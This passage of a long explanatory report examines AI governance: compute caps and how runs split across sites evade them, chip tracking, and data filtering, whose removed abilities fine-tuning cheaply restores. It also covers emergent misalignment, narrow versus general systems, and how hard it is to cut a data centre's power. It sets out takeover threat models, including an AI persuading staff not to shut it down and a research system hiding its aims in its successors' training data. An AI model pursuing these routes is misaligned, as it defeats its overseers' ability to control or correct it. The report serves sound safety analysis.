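Rahman doubts that limiting or monitoring internet traffic would stop such a run, because the sites need less than 40 megabits per second and can encrypt and disguise their traffic. Tracking chips is more promising, since a distributed run needs more of them than a central one. Known servers could also work out roughly where a chip is by timing its replies, because no reply can travel faster than light. If thousands of chips stopped responding, that would be a warning. MIRI's memory limit, equal to the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s, would help too. The 34-site configuration in the table exceeds it, with 2,304 gigabytes at each site, but the 2-site and 4,706-site configurations comply.

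An evader could also rent computing from several cloud companies and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this tactic and cites an objection from Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would check the use of every cloud cluster above the limit, so dividing the run among companies would not hide it. Mueller's objection is strongest if ordinary computers become good enough for frontier training. As long as developers need specialised chips, governments can control those chips without controlling all other computing.

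Even developers who follow the law have reasons to split training runs across sites. Rahman cites a design that would connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre to obtain 10 GW without overloading any local grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a smaller example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. Inspectors would have more places to visit, but even these sites are far larger than an evader would want.

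### Hidden chips and other countries

Chip tracking fails if enough chips are already missing. Someone could smuggle chips or stockpile them before an agreement takes effect, and registering only new chips would miss them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments search for existing chips through sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and, where necessary, police investigations. Owners could not write chips off as broken, because the agreement treats them as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Hidden chips would also lose value, since AI chips typically last only a few years and replacements would come from monitored factories. This makes a permanent secret programme difficult, but one secret training run would still be possible.

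Competition between countries is a harder problem than any of these technical loopholes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose letting members of an agreement keep using and trading AI chips under supervision, denying chips to countries outside it, and using sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who builds a dangerous system anyway. This could work if both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will did not exist.

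In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national law, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. They would also seek international agreements and export controls to stop development abroad. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so the agency would still need something measurable to limit before training begins. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, with President Trump resisting greater oversight and lawmakers concerned about competition from China.

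Growing investment is making a cap harder to impose. The cost of training a frontier model has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to figures Rahman cites, and the largest sites are now close to a gigawatt. A 100 MW limit would leave most of such a site idle, giving its owners a strong reason to fight the rule. But this spending also concentrates computing in places that inspectors could easily find.

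### Time and fewer places to watch

How long a ceiling would delay a dangerous model depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose such a model would take ten times as much computation to train as GPT-5, or about 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. If better algorithms cut this to a third each year, developers could train it within MIRI's 10²⁴ ceiling after about six years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, it would take about sixteen years. A breakthrough could abruptly shorten either period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

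The limit also lets governments concentrate on the supply of chips instead of searching every building with a fast internet connection. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can support the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips use, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. An evader who wanted 75,000 untracked chips would have to get them past monitors at these plants or gather them from older stock, and then keep thousands of sites secret for up to two years.

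## Can a system be made expert in one field and incapable in others?

Unlike a power cap, a limit on expertise would target the skills that a takeover requires, such as breaking into computers or misleading people. The British MP Sarah Edwards raised the idea with the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, according to a quotation in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a safety researcher's running notes with readers' replies. She asked why developers train models on everything in the world when public bodies would use them for very specific tasks.

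People use the word "narrow" for three different things:

- **One-field training.** The developer trains a model only on one field's data, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
- **Removal.** The developer trains a general model but keeps some body of knowledge out of it, or takes it out afterwards.
- **Restricted use.** A company takes an unaltered general model and confines it to certain tasks, for example with instructions to discuss only banking or a filter that blocks other requests.

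Restricting how a model is used doesn't reduce what it can do. A bank's chatbot that refuses to discuss chemistry still has the chemistry knowledge its underlying model learned, and a user can reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the restriction. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that jailbreaks that took little effort to find have bypassed even the classifiers frontier developers use to screen requests and answers. Withholding tools from the model works better, but only until somebody connects them.

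### Models trained on one field

One-field training works very well when a task has its own notation and plenty of data. The ESM-2 protein models read proteins as strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and learn by guessing hidden letters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied these models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* and credit specialised biological models with driving rapid advances in biotechnology, although they are smaller than frontier systems. ESM-2 never learned English and can't write it, so it can't persuade an administrator to reveal a password.

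Most work has no such notation. Contracts, complaints and patients' notes are written in ordinary language, and a model learns language from text on all kinds of subjects. General training also teaches skills that carry over between fields, such as following an argument or noticing an exception. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Harsha Nori tested GPT-4, a general model, on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With elaborate prompting but no extra medical training, it scored just over 90%, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much generality contributed. But Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with medical training added, so it depended on general training too.

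Training on broader data doesn't always make a system better at a specific task. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a protein model, its largest version became slightly better at predicting which parts of non-viral proteins touch. But proteins are an unusually self-contained subject, while useful and dangerous programming skills are nearly the same. One reader of O'Brien's notes suggested removing all programming from training data to make it harder for an AI to escape, but doubted that any government would require this, because coding is one of the main reasons companies pay for these systems.

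### Three ways to remove knowledge

If customers want general models, developers can still try to remove particular subjects from them. Data filtering does this before training. A program scores each document for dangerous content, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold.

Filtering whole documents misses the dangerous fragments that harmless documents often contain, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered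 model did about as well as random guessing on two medical exams and was not noticeably worse in other subjects.

Unlearning works on a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to train another one. In a widely used method called RMU, the developer trains the model a little further so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject moves towards a random pattern, while its activity on other subjects stays the same. But the knowledge may survive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes a similar argument that safety training often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can then bring the abilities back.

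Knowledge localisation lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to weights the developer can delete. During training, examples labelled as dangerous mainly change a reserved set of weights, which the developer removes before release. The method can tolerate imperfect labels because unlabelled examples on the same subject tend to use the reserved weights too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a refined version of the method, cites earlier work in which localisation succeeded even when only half of the harmful examples were labelled, a case where filtering fails. The developer also gets two models from one training run and can keep the complete one for trusted users.

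### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

They first had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. A milder version sent suspect documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered text for comparison.

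The standard test can overstate what a model knows. It offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

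Next, the team tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

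In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper, who co-led the work, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes too far, since the filtered models did improve, and an attacker could train for more than 10,000 steps.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that extra training steps are cheap, but expected good training data to be the main obstacle. The dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. This is a reasonable defence of filtering out secret or scattered knowledge, but it doesn't help much with subjects such as programming or persuasion, where anyone can find plenty of text.

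Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering worked better on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, where the unfiltered models had done best, and predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which the researchers already had, then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU.

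Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the strongest recent result in *DETER*, which describes a way to suppress a subject throughout training. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical articles, their model of about 1 billion parameters needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. It also lost some ability in biology, the closest neighbouring subject.

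| Experiment | Knowledge removed | Further training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtering | Weapons-related biology | 305 million tokens, about $50 | Partly restored |
| Maiwald and colleagues: filtering | Viral proteins | $47–79 of chip time | Restored |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Restored for medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering, then RMU | Medicine | 0.15 million tokens | Restored for medical text |
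| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering with suppression | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | Restored for medical text |

The twentyfold improvement is large only in relative terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data. The measure may exaggerate how quickly the knowledge returned, because a model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one after about eight times as much fine-tuning. Even so, with any of these methods, someone who has the weights and suitable data can recover the knowledge with relatively little training.

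These models are also tiny by commercial standards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published figures for a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express, October 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot acknowledges that the model can still identify security flaws, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026). Nobody has independently checked the results. If they are right, one generation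 of general progress more than offset the filtering.

### Knowledge that arrives later

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

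The 2025 paper played down the danger by arguing that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool themselves. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that this reasoning belonged to the era of chatbots. He knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from many AI agents that run his experiments day and night. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his paper was too optimistic. The paper's argument was also about people misusing a model. In a takeover, the AI system itself would be looking things up, so a person's ability to do the same would not reduce the danger.

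A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. One of O'Brien's readers argued that a model with a good general knowledge of physics and chemistry could reconstruct a bomb design without having seen one, and that developers could prevent this only by damaging the reasoning that makes the model useful. Reasoning alone can recover much of the missing knowledge in mathematics and programming, but it can't reveal a stranger's password or which mutations made a particular virus spread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

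### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often specialise a general model by fine-tuning it on one task. The model keeps its other abilities, and its behaviour can change far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples involved ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave some harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a broader set they had fixed in advance. The original model gave no such answers to the selected questions.

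When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the same kind of training had no such broad effect, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and this carried over to other subjects. Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect by training models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. An OpenAI team found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

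These were mostly answers to questions, and answering a question is very different from carrying out a plan. But the experiments rule out one simple version of the proposal, which assumes that training a general model for one job changes only how it does that job. They also fit O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why filtering prevents some things and not others. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small share of documents that a developer can remove, but a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to deceive, needs no particular facts and can arise from almost anything.

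*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar result for image models. A model trained on images after a filter had removed all the unsafe ones still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. After more training on only safe images, the rate rose to 25.3%.

### Drexler's distilled specialists

Long before these experiments, Drexler (2015) had proposed in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* that developers could separate the ability to learn from what a system knows. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that AI systems had become able to improve other AI systems, that nobody could read their inner workings, and that competition would lead people to use them anyway. He suggested the following procedure:

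1. Have an AI system rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible while it can still learn any subject it is taught. Facts take up space, so this squeezes them out. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down.
2. Teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, and record everything they receive.
3. Return each specialist to a saved state after a task, so that it doesn't accumulate information about the world.
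4. Connect several specialists for larger jobs, with another specialist to translate between them and the human users.

By limiting a system's training data, developers could control what it knows without having to understand its weights. However intelligent a system is, it can't guess the vocabulary of a language it has never encountered. Drexler thought that a superintelligent theorem prover or aircraft designer could work without any knowledge of politics.

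Drexler also identified the plan's main weaknesses. It may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge about the world, and people could assemble a risky system from safe parts. Today's language models create another problem because they seem to acquire much of their ability to learn and reason from the same huge body of text that gives them their facts. The training program is small and contains almost no knowledge, as Drexler observed, but it isn't yet an intelligent learner. Nobody has shown how to extract one from a trained model without the facts. Drexler assumed that advanced AI would do this work before AI systems became dangerous enough to resist.

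### Bounded AI and its critics

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, deals with systems closer to today's. It suggests that developers list the abilities a system needs for its job and those it must lack. They would aim for a range of capability in which the system is very valuable but can't cause a catastrophe. As a second layer of protection, people would have to be able to notice harmful effects and interrupt them in time.

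A laboratory assistant that searches for drugs, for example, must be able to read papers and design experiments, but must not understand human psychology well or have the computing skill to copy itself. This seems possible, at least in principle. A programming agent must be able to write software but not to improve itself, copy itself elsewhere or plant hidden flaws, and the required and forbidden skills are largely the same. Mateusz calls fields like this high-risk, says they are common, and excludes research on AI safety from the proposal because people understand it too poorly to set the bounds.

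Mateusz was optimistic partly because models' abilities were so uneven in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, and it was worse than the older GPT-4o at some language tasks. According to the proposal, though, this unevenness might not last. O'Brien's day-and-night agents suggest that the gap between knowing a subject and doing useful work in it has narrowed a great deal, at least in software.

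When a commenter asked how the idea differed from corrigibility, Mateusz replied that bounded systems would be too weak to need full corrigibility. The commenter also objected that bounded systems wouldn't stop other developers from building unbounded ones, and that a world sensible enough to refrain would not be rushing ahead now. Mateusz answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available and widely used. That may be true, but it is a hope about politics and doesn't answer the commenter's technical doubt. Nobody currently seems to know how to get excellent reasoning in one field without general reasoning as well.

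### What developers can build and verify now

Developers can build a model limited to one field, and outsiders can check much of what matters about it. They can inspect its training data and confirm that it accepts and produces only protein sequences, weather maps or chess moves. The model may still be dangerous within its field. For example, people could use a protein model to help design a pathogen.

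Developers can also keep a general model ignorant of a well-defined body of facts. Verifying this is harder, because a better attempt to extract the knowledge might succeed where earlier ones failed. Developers can be most confident when they keep the weights private, allow no outside fine-tuning and control what the model can look up. Under those conditions, the model's ability to use information it is given can even help, because developers can let only trusted users use it with a restricted database.

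Neither method produces a useful general assistant that can't persuade, plan or program. The experiments removed a single subject, whereas a truly narrow system would lack every subject but one. Persuasion and planning appear throughout ordinary writing, so discarding a small set of documents wouldn't remove them. The public bodies Edwards had in mind could use a narrow system to read scans or forecast floods, but to answer citizens' letters they would almost certainly need a general system with restrictions on its use.

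## Would a narrow system be too weak to take over?

The chess program Stockfish can beat any grandmaster, but it cannot represent the fact that somebody could switch off its computer. If every powerful AI system were like this, we could have superhuman help in many fields without facing an opponent that understood people. Several proposals build on this idea, though they limit different things.

### What each proposal would allow

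In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in AI that combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He points out that people are so effective because they combine all three. A system that did so at the level of the best people could replace them wholesale, and he would forbid it. He would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even without negligence. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from this liability.

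Keep The Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future* describes the systems Aguirre would allow, which he calls Tool AI. The least worrying systems have only one of autonomy, generality and high capability. For example, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of these, such as a brilliant general adviser that only answers questions, would be legal but would take a lot of work to manage. Any autonomous system would need a guarantee limiting what it can do, stated as a probability of failure with a justification for that number. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually supply such guarantees, but at present they work only for short programs and simple properties.

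In 2015, Eric Drexler suggested that developers keep specialist systems ignorant of the wider world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed limiting their tasks instead of their knowledge. A translation system, for example, might know more history, psychology and chemistry than any person, because such knowledge improves translations. But it would only translate the text it was given, then stop. Drexler imagines a large collection of such services, including some that develop new ones, which together could do anything people wanted. His proposal allows superhuman ability in every field, and even agents, if their jobs are bounded. He wants to avoid a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals, but he relies more on arguing that nobody would need one than on banning it.

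In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set out a company policy of building "humanist superintelligence", which would work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and would not have unlimited autonomy. Earlier that year a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for experienced doctors working without colleagues or reference books. But the system worked by prompting a general model, OpenAI's o3, to play the parts of a panel of doctors. Because it applied a general model to a narrow task, its result is weak evidence that Microsoft can build a superhuman doctor that knows only medicine.

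### Which skills does a takeover require?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that could give an AI system a decisive advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, explains that a system has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

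A takeover in steps like those described earlier seems to need several skills, because deceiving people, breaking into computers and raising money each take a different one. A system with only one of these skills would fail at the first step that needed another.

A narrow system could still make up for the abilities it lacks if it could use its one skill to get them. It might build them itself, or get people or other AI systems to supply them. How dangerous a narrow system is therefore depends a great deal on its field.

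### Hacking

Suppose a system is superhuman at breaking into computers and knows nothing else. It could enter most machines on the internet, steal passwords, empty accounts, delete logs and install copies of itself. General models can already do some of this, and by 2026 developers were restricting access to the models' best hacking abilities.

But a system with expertise only in computers couldn't do much with a government's servers once it controlled them. It couldn't identify the officials who mattered, reassure a suspicious administrator or get somebody to repair a cooling pump. Software can cause destruction without any such understanding, as NotPetya did in 2017. This malware, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage, but it didn't give any machine control over people's decisions.

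The outcome would also depend on the defenders. Drexler distinguishes superpowers from "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards but may give no advantage if others have them too. Defenders with an equally good system could find and repair flaws before an attacker used them. Drexler also notes that some operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees. Most software lacks them, so this defence would take years to build, and it would have to be in place before the attack.

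Real hacking is also broader than this example. Attackers often begin by deceiving an employee, and a system that can do that has skills well beyond computing.

### Persuasion

A system with superhuman powers of persuasion could recruit people with the skills it lacked. Political leaders usually take power this way, and few who seized a country could have built a tank or a radio transmitter. The system could talk staff out of shutting it down, raise money and find engineers to carry out its plans.

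In experiments, AI systems have already changed people's minds more effectively than skilled human debaters. But changing someone's opinion is much easier than persuading them to betray their employer, and in a real struggle other people and systems would be arguing against the AI.

A system that could persuade people in many fields probably wouldn't be narrow, though. To persuade a banker, a nurse and a general, it would have to understand banking, medicine and war, or at least talk about them convincingly. A system that could only sell insurance would be narrow, but of little use in a takeover.

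### Biology

A system expert only in biology might design a pathogen worse than any in nature. But it would still need a laboratory and someone to work in it, and it couldn't deceive the company that supplied the materials.

Even if somebody released the pathogen and it killed millions, the system wouldn't control anything. The survivors would run whatever institutions were left. The deaths would also threaten the system, since it would depend on people to maintain power stations and replace broken chips. Expertise in biology alone wouldn't enable a system to govern, though a broader system with robots to do this maintenance might use a pathogen as a weapon.

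### AI research

AI research is the exception, because a system that designs other systems can give them abilities it doesn't have. For example, a program might train another to hold a conversation without being able to do so itself. Bostrom's takeover scenario, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, begins with researchers building a system that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. The system then takes over most of the work of its own improvement, perhaps gains the superpowers it lacked, prepares in secret and finally acts openly.

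Such a system would need data and a great deal of computing power. This would be a serious obstacle if it had escaped onto stolen servers, because frontier training takes so much power. An AI company, however, would provide both to a system working inside it, because the company wants more capable general systems. By 2026 AI agents were writing much of the code at leading AI companies, though people still decided what to research.

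A misaligned research system would also have to pass its aim on to its successors without anyone noticing, for instance by altering their training data. It might manage this even if it knew little about people, because testing models for hidden aims is part of AI research, and the system would learn its overseers' methods through its ordinary work. Even if the research system had no bad aims, its successors might develop their own.

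Drexler agrees that automating AI research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He thinks people can automate it safely, because basic research need not affect the outside world and each component can have a limited task. But he accepts that the same AI services would make it easier to build the kind of agent he warns against, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. A law that limited each AI system to one field would therefore have to regulate AI research as strictly as it regulates general systems.

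### People who use narrow systems to do harm

Even if a narrow system could not seize control by itself, a person might be able to use it to do so. The person can supply the plan, the money and the understanding of other people that the system lacks.

Aguirre gives the example of a rich person who wants chemical weapons. Today that person would have to find chemists and convince them to do something plainly illegal, but an AI system could offer the same expertise with complete loyalty. Bostrom similarly argues that a system that only answers questions could make its operator immensely powerful, even if it works exactly as intended. Someone who used a narrow system to seize a government might hold power permanently, but this would be a takeover by a person, and limiting the system's understanding of the world would do little to prevent it.

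Making a system narrow can remove a safeguard. A general assistant can sometimes recognise that a request is malicious and refuse it. A protein model can't make that judgement, so its safety depends entirely on who can use it. Similarly, Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models because people who have the weights can usually remove the safety measures. He considers Tool AI "probably manageable", but only while it is comparable in power to the most advanced systems of early 2025. By late 2026 the leading systems were far more capable.

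Systems with narrow goals can also weaken people's control without anyone planning it. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible. A chatbot like this can take up a great deal of people's attention without having any wider goal.

### Joining narrow systems together

People could also combine narrow systems into a general one. A chemical company can do work that needs expertise in chemistry, finance, engineering and customer relations, even though no employee is an expert in all four. Like the company's managers, a planning layer would break a goal into tasks, send each task to a specialist system, check the results and change the plan if something went wrong.

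Drexler suggests that developers could represent every task and service by a long list of numbers, chosen so that similar tasks have similar lists. The planner would compare the lists to find the best service for each task. If none were suitable, it would have a development service build a new specialist system. Drexler agrees that the result would be general artificial intelligence.

He replies that general ability doesn't require a single agent with its own goals. People can consult one service and then ask a competing service to criticise the answer. If developers fix how a service responds and give it no memory of earlier tasks, it can't negotiate with other services or adjust its behaviour to suit them, which makes secret cooperation much harder. Curing cancer, for example, would involve separate systems for modelling cells, designing experiments and comparing research proposals, with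 people deciding which trials to run. None of these systems would have the whole goal, so none would have a reason to kidnap test subjects, as other researchers had suggested a single agent assigned to cure cancer might.

This is a good argument that a safe arrangement is possible, but it doesn't show that people will choose one. They could also connect the services to a planner that remembers everything, pursues a goal for months and acts without approval. Drexler acknowledges that combinations of services could behave like one powerful agent, even if nobody intended this, and says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

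The planner also needs broad knowledge. Dividing up a research project or a military campaign requires understanding what each part is for. In today's agents, a general language model usually does this job and calls narrower tools as needed, so the system is general even without those tools.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a further difficulty with planning systems. If people ask such a system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the system itself, which may be better than any person at carrying out the plan. The best plan may therefore be to give the system more power to act. People could refuse, but they would have to accept a worse plan.

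### Why people turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep giving AI systems more freedom to act because agents are more profitable. A person who has to approve every action slows the work down, and this matters more as the system gets faster. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the system becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, more than half of which is the person's minute. Removing the person would then more than double the speed, which no further speedup of the system could do.

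People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, human players mainly chose among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

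Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can look for the information it most needs. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached. Language models complicate this argument, since they learned most of what they know by predicting existing text. But developers now train them further through trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are turning their models into agents because users want agents.

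Drexler replies that competition favours AI control mainly where speed is essential, as in missile defence or financial trading. For long-term strategy, he argues, a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options, so leaders lose little by making the final choice. This is plausible for a head of government with a week to decide, but less convincing for staff who must approve hundreds of actions a day. Gwern cites signs that the US military's shortage of drone pilots was turning human control into a formality.

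### Where narrow systems remain profitable

Gwern's argument is about autonomy, though, and a system can become more autonomous without becoming broader. One of his examples is YouTube's recommendation system, which used to predict which video a person would watch next, until engineers trained it to consider the later effects of its recommendations as well. One of the engineers called this YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. The change made the system more like an agent, but it still only recommended videos.

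Trading software is similar. In 2012 a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital placed millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss nearly destroyed the company. But the program could only trade shares, and it had no means of hiding the error or resisting the people who stopped it.

Bostrom argues that an AI system limited too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent and escape its developers' control, while one limited too much is just another piece of dumb software. He also doubts that developers could replace general intelligence with specialised programs, because the economy contains too many kinds of work and the work keeps changing. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of new specialised programs. Bostrom anticipated this and warned that a system able to develop them would also have the skill to improve itself.

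The dilemma is much weaker in fields where breadth adds little. Being narrow didn't hold AlphaFold back, since knowing about politics wouldn't have made it better at predicting protein structures. Weather forecasting, fraud detection and ad ranking are similar. Companies and public agencies have used narrow systems for such work for years, and a general system would usually cost more to run without doing the work better.

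Narrow systems have fared less well in work that depends on language. Translation is Drexler's main example of a specialised service, but general language models now match or beat dedicated translation systems in many languages. Drexler expected developers to leave out abilities a task didn't need. In practice, it has often been cheaper to train one general model and use it for thousands of purposes than to train a specialist for each. Some of the most valuable jobs also need many of the skills a takeover would require. Running a large company, for example, involves planning, negotiating, managing money and protecting computer networks.

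Narrow systems would therefore be safe from takeover in much of science and industry, as long as AI research isn't among their fields. But *Superintelligence 13*, another of the reading group's summaries, warns that a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could overtake a limited one. Aguirre's liability rule would help by making general agents more expensive to deploy. This would give a hospital that wanted to read scans another reason to buy a narrow system, but a software company that wanted a programming agent would have no narrow substitute, so the rule might just raise the price.

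## How quickly could the power to a running system be cut?

A power cap or a limit on expertise has to be in place before a dangerous system starts work. Once a general system is running, people need a way to switch it off, and they usually think of cutting its electricity. Data centres are unusually hard to switch off from outside because their owners design them to keep the computers running through a power failure.

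### How a data centre survives a power cut

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre on a high-voltage line, and transformers lower the voltage in stages. Before the current reaches the servers, it passes through equipment that contains batteries. Nieboer's *Faults, Bottlenecks and an Energy Superpower* describes a common arrangement called double conversion, in which a rectifier turns the grid's alternating current into direct current and an inverter turns it back again. The battery is connected between the two, so it supplies the servers without any gap if the grid fails.

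The batteries typically last a few minutes, and diesel generators usually start in well under a minute. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two. A generator burns roughly 270 litres an hour for each megawatt it supplies, so a site with 1,000 H100 chips, which draws about 1.75 MW, would need some 23,000 litres to run for two days. That is less than a large road tanker carries, and the site could keep running for as long as fuel deliveries continued.

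Some sites also have their own power plants. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* distinguishes grid supply from on-site systems such as batteries, and from interim generators that power a site until it gets full grid service. If a site makes all its own electricity, the utility can't cut its power, and officials would have to shut off its gas instead.

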